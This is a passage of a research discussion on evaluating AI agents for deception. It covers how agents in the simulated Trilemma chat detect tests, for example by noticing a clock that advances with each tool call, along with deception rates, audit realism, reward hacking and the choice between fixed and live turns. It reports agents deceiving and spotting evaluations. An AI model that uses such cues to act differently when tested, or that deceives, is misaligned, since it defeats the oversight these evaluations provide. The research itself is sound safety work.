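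The agents in *Trilemma* work in a simulated office chat, where each new message starts a turn and the agent may stay silent. In their private reasoning, 90 of 350 agents suspected that someone had constructed the situation, and another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated. About 85% of the smaller group's remarks were about the clock, which moved forward each time an agent used a tool. One agent worked out that each check for new messages advanced the clock about five seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 checks. The clue was a badly simulated clock rather than an orderly conversation, so an imitation of live chat can also give a test away.

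Suspicion had no large effect on deception. Among agents with something to hide, the deception rate was 83% for those that suspected a test and 74% for those that noticed nothing. Most of the suspicious agents ran on two DeepSeek models, which deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test. The comparison included only 41 suspicious agents, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

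*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* tested whether more realistic opening messages made Petri's audits harder to tell from real conversations. A judge model mistook the new openings for real ones 47% of the time, up from 23%, but the full conversations were no more convincing than before. The judge often cited an overly neat story as a reason for flagging an audit, but rarely did so when it mistook a real conversation for a test. Both kinds of conversation alternated between a user and a model, so this is evidence about the order of events in the story rather than the timing of turns. The judge had also been asked to look for fakes, unlike a model in the middle of a task.

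Greater realism doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri with system prompts, tools and code from real deployments for its tests of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score. A judge then mistook an audit for a real interaction in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the models didn't cheat significantly more or less. According to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of a test, whereas in some other models lower awareness goes with less worrying behaviour.

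The scout experiment could test the effect of the schedule by counting how often agents mention being tested under each of the four schedules. The analysis could follow *Propensity Inference* (2026), which estimates how separate features of an environment, such as a conflict between goals or a threat to the AI, change the odds that a model mentions being tested. The schedule could be added as another feature. The count would still miss agents that suspect a test without mentioning it.

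### The case for fixed turns

Live chat makes experiments harder to repeat. A small delay can change which message an agent reads first, which may change the rest of the game. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced Concordia, warns that running players' turns at the same time "often leads to inconsistencies", although it saves a lot of time. The *Trilemma* researchers can't guarantee that repeating a run will reproduce it, so they plan to release complete records of all their runs.

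Fixed turns avoid many of these problems. They also give agents equal chances to speak and remove the misleading delays of a live chat. Models still vary between runs, but the schedule adds no further variation. Other researchers can also repeat a turn-based test easily. These advantages may matter more than realism when researchers compare two models or check whether a new training method reduces lying.

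Fixed turns are also realistic for systems that call their agents one after another, but not for agents that share an inbox or group chat.

Researchers could check whether fixed turns are good enough by testing a handful of models in both round-robin and live chat, without running every test live. If the models that deceive most under one schedule also deceive most under the other, the round-robin test is adequate for ranking them, even if its deception rates are too high or too low. If the order changes, people shouldn't use a ranking from fixed turns to choose a model for live work.
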